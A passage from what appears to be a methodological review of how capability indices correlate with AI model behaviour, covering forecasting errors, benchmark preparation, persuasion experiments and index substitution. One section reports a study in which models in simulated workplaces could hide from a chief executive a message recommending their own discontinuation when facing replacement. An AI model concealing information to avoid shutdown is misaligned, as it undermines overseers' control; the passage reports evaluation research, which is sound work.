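Within Qwen 2.5, the Spearman correlation between size and score is −0.09, so there is no steady trend. In Gemma 2, the score falls with size. When Manek asked the Gemma models directly whether a prompt came from a test, their accuracy also fell with size, from 77.0% to 50.7%.

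This contradicts a universal law, but it does not show that mixing families created the original trend. Manek's 11 models, which come from different families or versions, still have a correlation of −0.52 when pooled. The earlier study used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and excluded Qwen from its main analysis because of suspected test-data contamination. Its appendix shows that the Qwen models did not follow the trend. Manek found no sign that any of the models had memorised the test questions, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen.

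## Experiments that change the model directly

The correlations so far compare models as their developers released them. Researchers who have a model's weights can instead vary things that contribute to its index score, such as size or post-training, and measure how the outcome changes.

### Four versions of Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 in several sizes, each as a base model, which has had only the initial training on text, and as an instruct model, which has also had post-training. Merrill and colleagues compared the base and instruct models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (70B and 405B). They did not train these four models themselves, but the models differ mainly in the two factors under study, size and post-training.

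Each model forecast the same 200 artificial series. Half were simulated epidemics, which grow fast and then collapse, and half rose in a straight line. Each model received 60 days of numbers and continued the list for up to 210 days, ten times per series. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave all four models only numbers and did not ask for percentiles. They also stored all four at the same eight-bit precision.

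| Error (CRPS) 210 days ahead | 70B base | 70B instruct | 405B base | 405B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, median | 190 | 230 | 680 | 23,000 |
| Epidemics, trimmed mean | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Straight lines, median | 5.3 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Straight lines, trimmed mean | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The trimmed mean leaves out the 10% of series with the largest errors and the 10% with the smallest. On the epidemics, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, and the instruct models did worse than the base models. The instruct model's error was at least ten times the base model's on 41% of the epidemics at 70B and 63% at 405B.

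The largest errors are absurd, since the simulated populations never exceed one million people, but the models continued the growth without a ceiling. Growth of 10% a day multiplies a number by about 490 million over 210 days, and growth of 15% a day multiplies it by about 6 trillion. A forecast whose daily growth factor is only 1.1% higher therefore ends up ten times as high. Over 16 days, the factor would have to be about 15% higher to produce the same gap, which helps explain why no epidemic passed the tenfold threshold at that horizon. At 90 days, the shares that passed it were 27% and 51%. The models do extrapolate differently, but the difference is smaller than the tenfold errors suggest.

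All four models forecast the same series, so Merrill and colleagues compared their errors series by series with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. An error of 10⁵⁰ counts only as the highest rank, so a few extreme forecasts cannot determine the result. Model size had a significant effect in both the base and the instruct models, and post-training had a significant effect at both sizes.

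The researchers also tested for an interaction, that is, whether post-training does more damage in the larger model. Going from 70B to 405B multiplied the base model's median error by 3.6, and post-training multiplied the 70B model's by 1.2. If the two effects simply multiplied, the 405B instruct model would have a median error of about 800, but it was 23,000. The interaction was significant (p < 0.0001). Because this test on raw errors mostly reflects the very large 405B errors, the researchers repeated it on logarithms, which compares ratios, and the interaction remained significant (p < 0.001).

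Merrill and colleagues describe the result for straight lines as null, which is nearly right. Post-training did raise the 70B model's error by a small but significant 20%, but it made no difference at 405B, so the interaction was in the opposite direction (p = 0.029). No series had a tenfold increase at either size.

The straight lines help rule out the unusual input format as the explanation. Instruct models normally receive a conversation rather than a bare list of numbers, but if that had caused their failures, they should have failed on the straight lines too.

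However, there is only one model of each kind, so the effect of size depends on a single pair of sizes.

### Changing the series instead of the model

The straight lines in the Llama experiment have neither fast growth nor a collapse, so they cannot show which of the two causes the large errors. To address this, Merrill and colleagues ran a companion experiment in which they returned to models from many developers, changed the series, and asked for percentiles.

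One set contained 50 simulated epidemics. The number of new infections each day was:

new infections = β × S × I / N

Here S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number currently infected, N is the population and β is how easily the disease spreads. At first almost everyone can catch it, so infections grow exponentially. Between day 70 and day 149 an intervention cuts β by 30–70%. The other set grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly.

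The correlation between the ECI and forecast quality was −0.62 on the epidemics (27 models, interval −0.83 to −0.26) and +0.61 on the straight lines (30 models, interval +0.30 to +0.82). Both tests used nearly the same models, so the inverse scaling on the epidemics must involve fast growth and cannot come from a general weakness of high-scoring models at forecasting numbers or stating percentiles.

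This experiment manipulates only the task, so a post-training method that the leading developers share could still explain the contrast.

The paper is inconsistent about the straight lines. One appendix describes the correlation as null at all horizons, while another gives +0.52 (p = 0.006) for what appears to be the same test. That p-value fits a panel of about 27 models rather than 30, so the second result may come from a smaller panel, but that would not explain why the first appendix calls the correlation null. None of the versions shows inverse scaling, so the main conclusion still holds, but it is less certain that capable models do better on these series.

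| | Growth reverses | Growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | ρ = −0.62 | Not tested |
| Straight line | ρ = +0.61 (temporary drop), +0.70 (permanent drop) | Tested only on the four Llama models |

Merrill and colleagues did not test fast growth without a reversal because they expected no correlation and thought the test would add little. The test would have been useful, since a positive correlation would confirm that capable models lose their advantage only when growth ends.

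A smaller concern is that the fastest epidemics the simulation settings allow would peak around day 30. Unless the researchers removed such cases, some of the 60-day histories already include the decline. These series would probably weaken the contrast, because a model is less likely to forecast further growth when its input includes the peak.

### The same training for every model before a test

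Other experiments focus on the benchmark scores that go into an index. Researchers give every model the same additional training before a test, so that scores depend less on how well developers prepared their models for it.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks that were prominent at the time, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted this equation:

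A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its training compute, and r is the score from random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold c and then rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

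The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was small and no longer significant. Accuracy still rose with compute, so the extra training had not just made all the models alike.

They also created the lead artificially by training copies of older models on the practice material. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than newer models had outperformed older ones, and the gap disappeared once both groups had received the same further training. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the researchers chose which models got the practice.

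Memorised test questions probably don't explain the lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, which selects the answer that the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They had a large lead when the researchers listed the same answers as multiple-choice options. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without necessarily having more knowledge.

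Differences between model families shrank in the same way. Before the common training, Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly better than Llama 2 at the same compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. The 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, including instruct models. They fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 versions. They measured how similarly two benchmarks rank the models with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

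| | Models as released | After common training |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Share of model pairs in the same order | 76% | 88% |
| First component's share of variance, all families | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share of variance, Qwen only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, so most of the models' apparent strengths and weaknesses on particular tests seem to reflect preparation. The same models were tested before and after, so their wide range of sizes cannot explain why the first component grew. It grew even among the Qwen models, which come from a single developer. Successive releases from one developer can evidently differ in preparation too, and developer fixed effects would not remove that difference.

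This supports the worry that an index partly measures how much developers prepared for its benchmarks. An index based on scores taken after every model receives the same training would be less affected by that preparation, and it might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) analyses benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that, under mild conditions, giving models the same training before the test produces a single equilibrium in which they rank by underlying quality. Current benchmarks produce games with no equilibrium.

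But such an index would measure how well a model could perform after further training, while most studies of behaviour concern the model as users get it. If a developer's preparation improved a model's forecasting as well as its benchmark scores, removing the effect of that preparation from the index would remove part of what explains the forecasts. The method also requires permission to train the model and training data for every benchmark, which many newer benchmarks lack. Zhang and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

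### The same post-training for models of different sizes

The same approach can remove developers' influence on the outcome. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used it to test whether larger models are more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The model tried to persuade the participant of a given position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

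To compare model sizes, the researchers trained open-weight Qwen and Llama models for conversation on the same 100,000 example dialogues. They also tested models that their developers had post-trained, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

| Models | Gain in persuasion for ten times the compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common post-training | +1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | +0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |
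| All models | +1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |

With common post-training, larger models were clearly more persuasive. Among the commercial models, which developers had post-trained in their own ways, the trend was too weak to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two slopes was significant (−1.39 points, interval −2.72 to −0.11). A researcher who tested only the commercial models might have concluded that scale hardly matters.

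Part of the contrast may arise because compute varied about 5,000-fold among the models with common post-training but only about 350-fold among the others. Most of the compute figures for the others are also outside estimates. Some differences between families remained even with common post-training. The five models with the least compute in that group are all Qwen models and the three with the most are all Llama models, so some of the slope could reflect a difference between Alibaba's and Meta's initial training.

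Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. By the slope for all models, the same gain would take about 160 times the compute. Attributing the gain to post-training assumes that the two versions differ in nothing else, which the researchers had to infer because OpenAI does not publish the details.

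Hackenburg and colleagues also changed persuasiveness directly. They trained a separate model to predict which reply would persuade most, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and used the one it ranked highest. This added 2.32 points on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. It raised the 8B model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o, which had an estimated 50 times as much training compute. An index used to explain persuasion would not capture this gain unless the method also raised the model's benchmark scores.

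The accuracy of the models' claims followed a similar pattern. Among models given the same post-training, larger ones made more accurate claims. This trend did not appear among the commercial models, where GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of the much newer GPT-4.5.

### Size and post-training are not an index score

Most of these experiments need open weights, which excludes the commercial models at the top of most panels. In the ECI list that Merrill and colleagues used, the one Llama model scores 128, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo scores lower. Experiments on Llama 3.1 can therefore show that size and post-training can cause very high forecasts, but the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 may have another cause, such as training for reasoning. Other model families might also respond differently, because developers post-train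 their models in different ways.

Merrill and colleagues note that post-training, the step from base to instruct, combines reinforcement learning from human feedback with instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on answer formats. Meta does not release the intermediate versions, so nobody outside the company can test which of these makes the forecasts worse. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown the same interaction when models give percentiles, which is the format used in the main study.

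The experiment also does not measure how much the ECI changes from one Llama model to the next. If both size and post-training raise a model's index score, the Llama results are consistent with the negative correlation across developers, but they do not show how much of that correlation comes from size, from post-training or from other differences between companies. Size and post-training need not affect the index and the outcome in a fixed proportion. For example, two post-training recipes could raise benchmark scores equally, while one makes forecasts bolder and the other makes them more cautious.

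A more direct test would be to apply several post-training recipes to the same base model, then run both the index's benchmarks and the forecasting task on every version. If forecasts got worse whenever benchmark scores rose, regardless of the recipe, capability would be a much more convincing explanation. If they got worse only under some recipes, the index would be a proxy for a particular way of training.

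## Repeating the analysis with a different index

Researchers can repeat an analysis with a second published index, keeping the same models and outcomes and replacing only the capability scores. This does not require training several versions of a frontier model, which few researchers can do. If the correlation disappears, it may have depended on how the first index's publisher chose and weighted its tests.

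### How a new weighting changes the order

In this invented example, two models take the same four groups of tests:

| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Index with equal weights | Index with coding at 40%, the rest at 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 44 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 40 | 36 | 44 | 47.2 |

Model A leads on the first index and model B leads on the second, although neither model has changed. If the other three groups share the remaining weight equally, B scores higher than A whenever coding makes up more than 28.6% of the index.

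A new version of the same index can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose one model led another by 2 points on version 4.3 of the AA Index, and by an average of 10 points on the tests that version 5.0 dropped, which made up 35% of the total. Those tests added 3.5 points to its lead, and the other 65% of the index subtracted 1.5 points. If the two models are equal on the replacement tests and the other weights stay the same, the second model leads by 1.5 points on version 5.0.

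Switching to a domain-specific index can move all of a developer's models in the same direction. Most Claude models would rise relative to others if a study replaced the general ECI with the software engineering version, and fall if it used the mathematics version.

*AI Revealed Preferences* lists two scores from Artificial Analysis for each of its 20 models, the AA Index and a separate Coding Index. Their Spearman correlation is 0.97. These are the six models with an AA Index between 38 and 50:

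| Model | AA Index | AA Coding Index |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 40 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 50 | 42 |

GPT-5.2 is 3 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the general index and 8 points behind it on the coding index. Among these six models, the correlation between the two indices is only 0.06. This part of the list contains the two largest changes of rank, so the indices agree better on other parts. Still, a high correlation across a wide panel is little evidence that the indices agree on models of similar capability.

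### Near-tied models

Even the choice of questions within a single benchmark can decide which of two close models ranks higher. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested this on five older benchmarks. "DIF" stands for differential item functioning, a term from educational testing that means one group of test-takers does better on a question than another group of equal ability. Here the groups are the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi model families.

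They estimated the chance that model m from family f answers question i correctly as:

P(correct) = σ(η_im + b_i + δ_if)

The term η_im is what the model's abilities predict for this question, b_i is how easy the question is, and δ_if is the family's remaining advantage or disadvantage. The gap between the largest and smallest δ_if measures how much a question separates the families. Within each subject and difficulty level, Zheng and Yang kept the half of the questions with the smallest gaps, then reweighted them so that every subject and level counted as much as before.

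To avoid ranking models on questions chosen with those same models, the study split the models' owners into two halves. It selected questions using one half's models, ranked the other half's models, and then swapped the halves. It also drew 1,000 random selections of questions with the same length and composition, because any shorter test will reorder some models by chance.

The table covers pairs of models from different families and owners whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point.

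| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by the selected questions | Reversed by random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, nearly half of these near-tied pairs reversed order. On WinoGrande, the selected questions reversed no more pairs than random questions did, but even random questions reversed a third of them. Across all pairs from different families, only 2.5–4.2% reversed.

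Differences between families explain only part of the extra reversals. On the four benchmarks with an effect, near-tied models from the same family also changed places about 10 percentage points more often than they did with random questions. For models from different families, this excess was 7 to 18 points larger. No family gained on every benchmark, so some of these shifts should cancel in an index that combines many tests.

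### When a new index can reverse the sign

How far a correlation can move depends on how closely the two indices agree. Let r be the correlation between them and q the correlation between the first index and the outcome. If we give every variable a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, we can split the outcome Y and the second index Z into a part that follows the first index X and a remainder:

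- Y = qX + √(1 − q²) · U
- Z = rX + √(1 − r²) · V

U and V are the remainders, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Neither correlates with X. The correlation between the outcome and the second index is therefore:

corr(Y, Z) = rq + √((1 − r²)(1 − q²)) · corr(U, V)

Since corr(U, V) lies between −1 and +1, the new correlation must lie within rq ± √((1 − r²)(1 − q²)). If the two indices correlate positively, the correlation is certain to keep its sign only if |rq| is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides reduces this condition to r² + q² > 1. The result also holds for Spearman correlations, because they are ordinary correlations between ranks.

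| Correlation between the indices (r) | Possible correlation with the second index if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.20 to 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.97 | 0.27 to 0.70 |

Switching to a different index can reverse the sign of a correlation even in ordinary data. In this invented panel of five models, the two indices correlate at 0.6, but the outcome correlates at +0.5 with the first index and −0.2 with the second.

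| Model | Rank on the first index | Rank on the second index | Rank on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The condition shows which of the ECI correlations in earlier studies would be safe.

| Result | ρ with the ECI | Agreement a second index needs to guarantee the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecasting skill in November (24 models) | 0.86 | 0.51 |
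| Long-range forecasts by OpenAI's models (10) | −0.80 | 0.60 |
| Giving way under pressure (60) | −0.64 | 0.77 |
| Long-range forecasts in the strategy game (28) | −0.42 | 0.91 |
| FreeCiv events of middling probability (24) | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 with the ECI across 28 models. With a different index, the correlation would be certain to stay negative only if that index correlated with the ECI at more than 0.91 among the same models. Gringras and Salahshoor found a Spearman correlation of 0.918 between the ECI and the Arena rating across 53 models. If that figure held for the forecasting panel, the correlation with the Arena rating would lie between about −0.75 and −0.03, so it would still be negative but might be close to zero.

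Guaranteeing statistical significance is much harder. With 28 models, the threshold for significance is −0.37. The correlation of −0.42 is guaranteed to stay beyond that threshold only if the two indices correlate at more than 0.998, which would make them nearly the same ranking.

These limits describe the worst case, in which whatever distinguishes the second index from the first also drives the outcome. A developer could produce something like this if, for example, its models forecast unusually well and also have a pleasant style that raises their Arena rating. If the second index instead differs from the first in ways unrelated to the outcome, corr(U, V) is zero and the new correlation is rq. With r at 0.918, the −0.42 would become −0.39.

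If a study adjusts for the developer, r must be the correlation between the indices after the same adjustment. The fixed-effects result for the strategy game, −0.76, requires an r of only 0.65. But subtracting each developer's average removes much of the variation that makes the indices correlate, so r may be below even 0.65.

### The preference study with six other measures

*AI Revealed Preferences* includes the most detailed re-analysis. It took 15 correlations between the AA Index and features of the models' behaviour, and recalculated them with each of six other measures in place of the index. These were the Arena rating with a correction for the style of the answers, the Arena rating without it, the ECI, GPQA Diamond, the AA Coding Index and the model's release date. The six measures' Spearman correlations with the AA Index ranged from 0.75 (the uncorrected Arena rating) to 0.97 (GPQA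 Diamond and the Coding Index).

Fourteen of the 15 correlations kept their sign with all six measures. The exception, which concerns how often models choose the shorter version of a creative task, had been close to zero to begin with. But the size of the correlations varied, as these four Spearman correlations show:

| Measure of capability | Cycles in preferences | Tedium aversion, models that always reason | Length of free essays | Tool calls in free time |
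|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA Index | −0.65 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Arena rating | −0.63 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Arena, corrected for style | −0.69 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| ECI | −0.76 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| GPQA Diamond | −0.82 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Release date | −0.57 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| AA Coding Index | −0.59 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The finding that more capable models have fewer cycles in their preferences is the most robust of the four. Because the AA Index and the Arena rating correlate at r = 0.75, the correlation in the repeated analysis could have fallen anywhere from −0.99 to +0.02, so a negative sign was not quite guaranteed. It was −0.63, stronger than the −0.49 expected if the two measures differed only in irrelevant ways.

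The correlation between capability and tedium aversion is less robust. Among the nine models that always reason, it is strong with the AA Index but weak with either Arena rating. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so whether this one is significant depends on the choice of index. The tendency of capable models to write longer essays nearly disappears with the Arena ratings.

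Some of the variation comes from changes in the panel. Epoch AI had no ECI for four of the 20 models, including Grok 4.1 and Mistral Large, and five had no GPQA Diamond score. Of the nine reasoning models, only seven had an ECI and six a GPQA score, so the highest value in the table, 0.94, comes from six models. Recalculating the AA Index correlation on the same six would separate the effect of the measure from that of the missing models. The sign guarantee also does not apply when the panels differ.

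The 14 preserved signs count as fewer than 14 independent confirmations, because the outcomes come from the same 20 models and several are closely related, such as the number of tool calls and the number of turns in a session.

The most revealing of the six measures is release date, which preserved the 14 signs as well as the others did even though it is not a test of capability. Passing this check therefore cannot show that capability, rather than something else that changed over time, explains the behaviour. The researchers explicitly do not claim that any of these measures is the cause.

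### The lag of academic papers on three scales

Gringras and Salahshoor used an index as an outcome measure rather than an explanatory variable, to find how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available. Most papers do not give test dates, so the researchers usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. They then repeated the analysis with the Arena rating and the AA Index.

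| | ECI | Arena rating | AA Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 12,668 | 11,836 | 10,192 |
| Median gap | 10.45 | 94.43 | 5.0 |
| Increase in the gap per year | 4.07 | 28.8 | 6.92 |
| Median tier lag | 12.63 | 111.89 | 0 |

The median gap is positive on all three scales, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers compare each paper's model with the highest-scoring one available. The yearly increase in the gap is a better test, since the definition doesn't require the gap to grow. The gap grew on every scale, whether the researchers assumed that testing took place on the day of publication or up to a year earlier.

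The gap's growth rate relative to its size differs between indices. At the estimated rates, the gap would grow by its median size in about 2.6 years on the ECI and 3.3 years on the Arena rating, but in less than nine months on the AA Index. The conclusion that papers are falling further behind is therefore robust, but a statement about the speed would need to specify the index.

The tier lag is narrower. It measures how much better a related model would have been than the one a paper tested, as when a paper tests GPT-4o mini although GPT-4o is available. The two models must belong to the same family and have been released within 90 days of each other. The untested model must also have the higher ECI, so every tier lag on the ECI is positive by definition. On the other two scales the lag can be zero or negative, and the median on the AA Index was zero.

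Gringras and Salahshoor do not identify why the AA median is zero. It could come from tied scores, or from matching two models to the same entry in the index. Either could have a large effect because the analysis involves so few pairs of models. Of the 4,014 papers in this analysis, 2,588 tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, so the median on the ECI is the difference between those two models' scores. If the AA data gave them the same score, that alone could explain a median of zero.

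The ECI result is also sensitive to this pair. The dates in the researchers' data put the two models 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, which is outside the limit. Correcting that date lowers the median tier lag from 12.63 to 8.54 ECI points.

The study also treated a paper as failing on capability if the gap was at least 12 ECI points, roughly one generation of models. This was the 53rd percentile of all gaps, so the study used the same percentile on the other scales, which gave thresholds of 94.7 Arena points and 5 AA points. Two other criteria covered how papers tested the model and how they described their conclusions. The share of papers that failed on all three was 8.9% with the ECI, 7.9% with the Arena rating and 10.8% with the AA Index. Matching percentiles keeps the share of papers above the capability threshold roughly constant, so these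 results may be closer together than if the threshold had been chosen independently on each scale.

### Time horizons and strategic behaviour

METR's time horizon is another alternative to the ECI. Epoch AI's early estimate of 5 ECI points per doubling can be written as:

H₂ / H₁ ≈ 2^((ECI₂ − ECI₁) / 5)

H₁ and H₂ are the time horizons of two models. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are 5 points apart, so the formula predicts that the time horizon doubles from 293 to 586 minutes, but METR measured 719. If the formula were exact, both measures would rank all models identically, and any Spearman correlation would be the same with either measure. Switching measures can therefore change a Spearman correlation only if some models depart from the formula.

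*Propensity Inference* used both measures. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces where they could do something that people would disapprove of. In one, an AI assistant could hide a message from the chief executive that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied six strategic features of these situations, such as whether the model faced replacement or had goals that conflicted with the company's, and six non-strategic ones, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant material.

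They then measured how much of each model's behaviour the strategic features explained:

share = (A − B + C) / 2C

A is the improvement in a statistical model's fit from including only the strategic features, B is the improvement from including only the non-strategic ones, and C is the improvement from including all 12. Suppose these are 60, 50 and 100. The strategic features then improve the fit by 60 if they are added first and by 100 − 50 = 50 if they are added last. Their share of the total improvement is the average of 60 and 50, divided by 100, which is 55%. This share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

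To look for a trend with capability, the researchers divided the models into four groups, mainly by time horizon. They placed models that METR had not tested by using their release dates and the capabilities of related models. They found no clear rise or fall in the role of strategic features. They then plotted the share for individual models against the ECI and again saw no strong trend.

The two measures differ enough to make repeating the analysis a real check. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have an ECI of 147 in the forecasting study's list, but Gemini is in the second-lowest group and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in the highest. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are also in a higher group than Gemini, despite their lower ECI of 143. Part of the reason may be that METR's tasks mostly involve software, at which Claude models do better than their general ECI suggests.

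Even so, two inconclusive results do not rule out a relationship. With 17 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so both analyses could miss a moderate trend. When the correlation is near zero, the sign guarantee applies only if the two measures agree almost perfectly.

The grouping also mixes capability with developer. All three Google models are in the second group and all three Meta models are in the lowest, while seven of the eight Anthropic models are in the top two. Irrelevant material, which produced one of the study's two clearest trends, made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and had almost no effect on Google's. The researchers conclude that this effect varies between model families rather than with capability, although the differences look like a steady trend when the models are arranged by capability group. Replacing the time horizon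 with the ECI would not have revealed this, since Meta's models score low on both.

The choice of situations mattered more than the choice of index. When the researchers left out four workplaces where the supposed misbehaviour might have been well-intentioned, strategic features explained noticeably less of the behaviour in the two most capable groups. The other clear trend, that more capable models respond more strongly to conflicting goals, also became much weaker.

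### Indices that share benchmarks

Two indices that use the same tests will agree partly because they contain the same numbers. Suppose each index gives a weight w to a shared set of tests and the remaining weight to its own tests. If the three sets are completely unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the indices is:

r = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Two indices with half of their weight on shared tests correlate at 0.5. With 70% on shared tests, they correlate at 0.84, even though the tests that differ are uncorrelated. In the 70% case, an outcome that correlates at 0.5 with the shared tests and not at all with the others would correlate at 0.46 with both indices. Both correlations would come from the shared tests, so the second would not be independent confirmation of the first.

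Real indices overlap in this way. GPQA Diamond is one of the benchmarks used to calculate the ECI, and it was also part of the AA Index until September 2026. These three are therefore not independent measures of capability in the preference study. The Coding Index comes from the same publisher as the AA Index, which also contains coding tests.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that its estimate of how strongly demand responds to capability is stable across different sets of benchmarks. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on any single benchmark, such as one that developers had trained for heavily. But the study takes its capability data from Artificial Analysis, so a fault in how that firm tests models could affect every set.

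The study's main prediction, how fast an unchanged model loses revenue share, does not depend on the index's units. It is the sensitivity of demand to capability multiplied by the growth in rivals' capability. If every score on the index were doubled, the sensitivity would halve and the growth would double, leaving the prediction the same. A new weighting could still change the prediction if it changed which rivals improved most. The sensitivities from two indices can be compared only after converting them to common units, such as standard deviations.

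The Arena rating is a more independent check on the ECI because it comes from votes rather than benchmark scores. But a confound such as the developer can affect both. Repeating the analysis with a second index can therefore expose errors in measuring capability, but it doesn't separate capability from everything else developers do.

### Choosing the index after seeing the results

A researcher who tries several indices and reports the most striking result is more likely to report a false positive. If seven unrelated indices each had a 5% chance of producing a false positive, the chance of getting at least one would be about 30%. Real indices are related, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

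Selective reporting can also exaggerate a real effect. In the preference study, a researcher could have described the link between capability and tedium aversion in reasoning models as almost perfect (0.94, with GPQA Diamond) or as weak (0.25, with the style-corrected Arena rating). Either choice would be easy to defend afterwards, because GPQA Diamond measures scientific reasoning without depending on voters' tastes, and the Arena rating covers the kinds of requests people make. *AI Revealed Preferences* avoids the problem by publishing all seven sets of results. Its reason for preferring the AA Index also does not depend on those results. Many of the current models score too close to the maximum on MMLU, which an earlier study had used.

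Committing to an index in advance is a stronger safeguard. Gringras and Salahshoor registered the ECI gap as their outcome and also published the results on the other two scales, including the unfavorable result of zero. They had also registered three alternative weightings of the ECI's benchmarks, one using only coding and mathematics, but did not report results for them. Because the plan is public, readers can at least see that this check is missing.

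Their plan was also to discuss the discrepancy if the correlation between the ECI and the Arena rating fell below 0.80. That is a reasonable warning level, but when two indices correlate at 0.80, a behaviour's correlation with one is guaranteed to have the same sign as its correlation with the other only if the first is stronger than 0.6. Many correlations between capability and behaviour are weaker than that. A study that expects a correlation of about 0.4 would do better to name its second index in advance, along with the version and date of the scores, and to report the correlation with each index for the models that appear in both.
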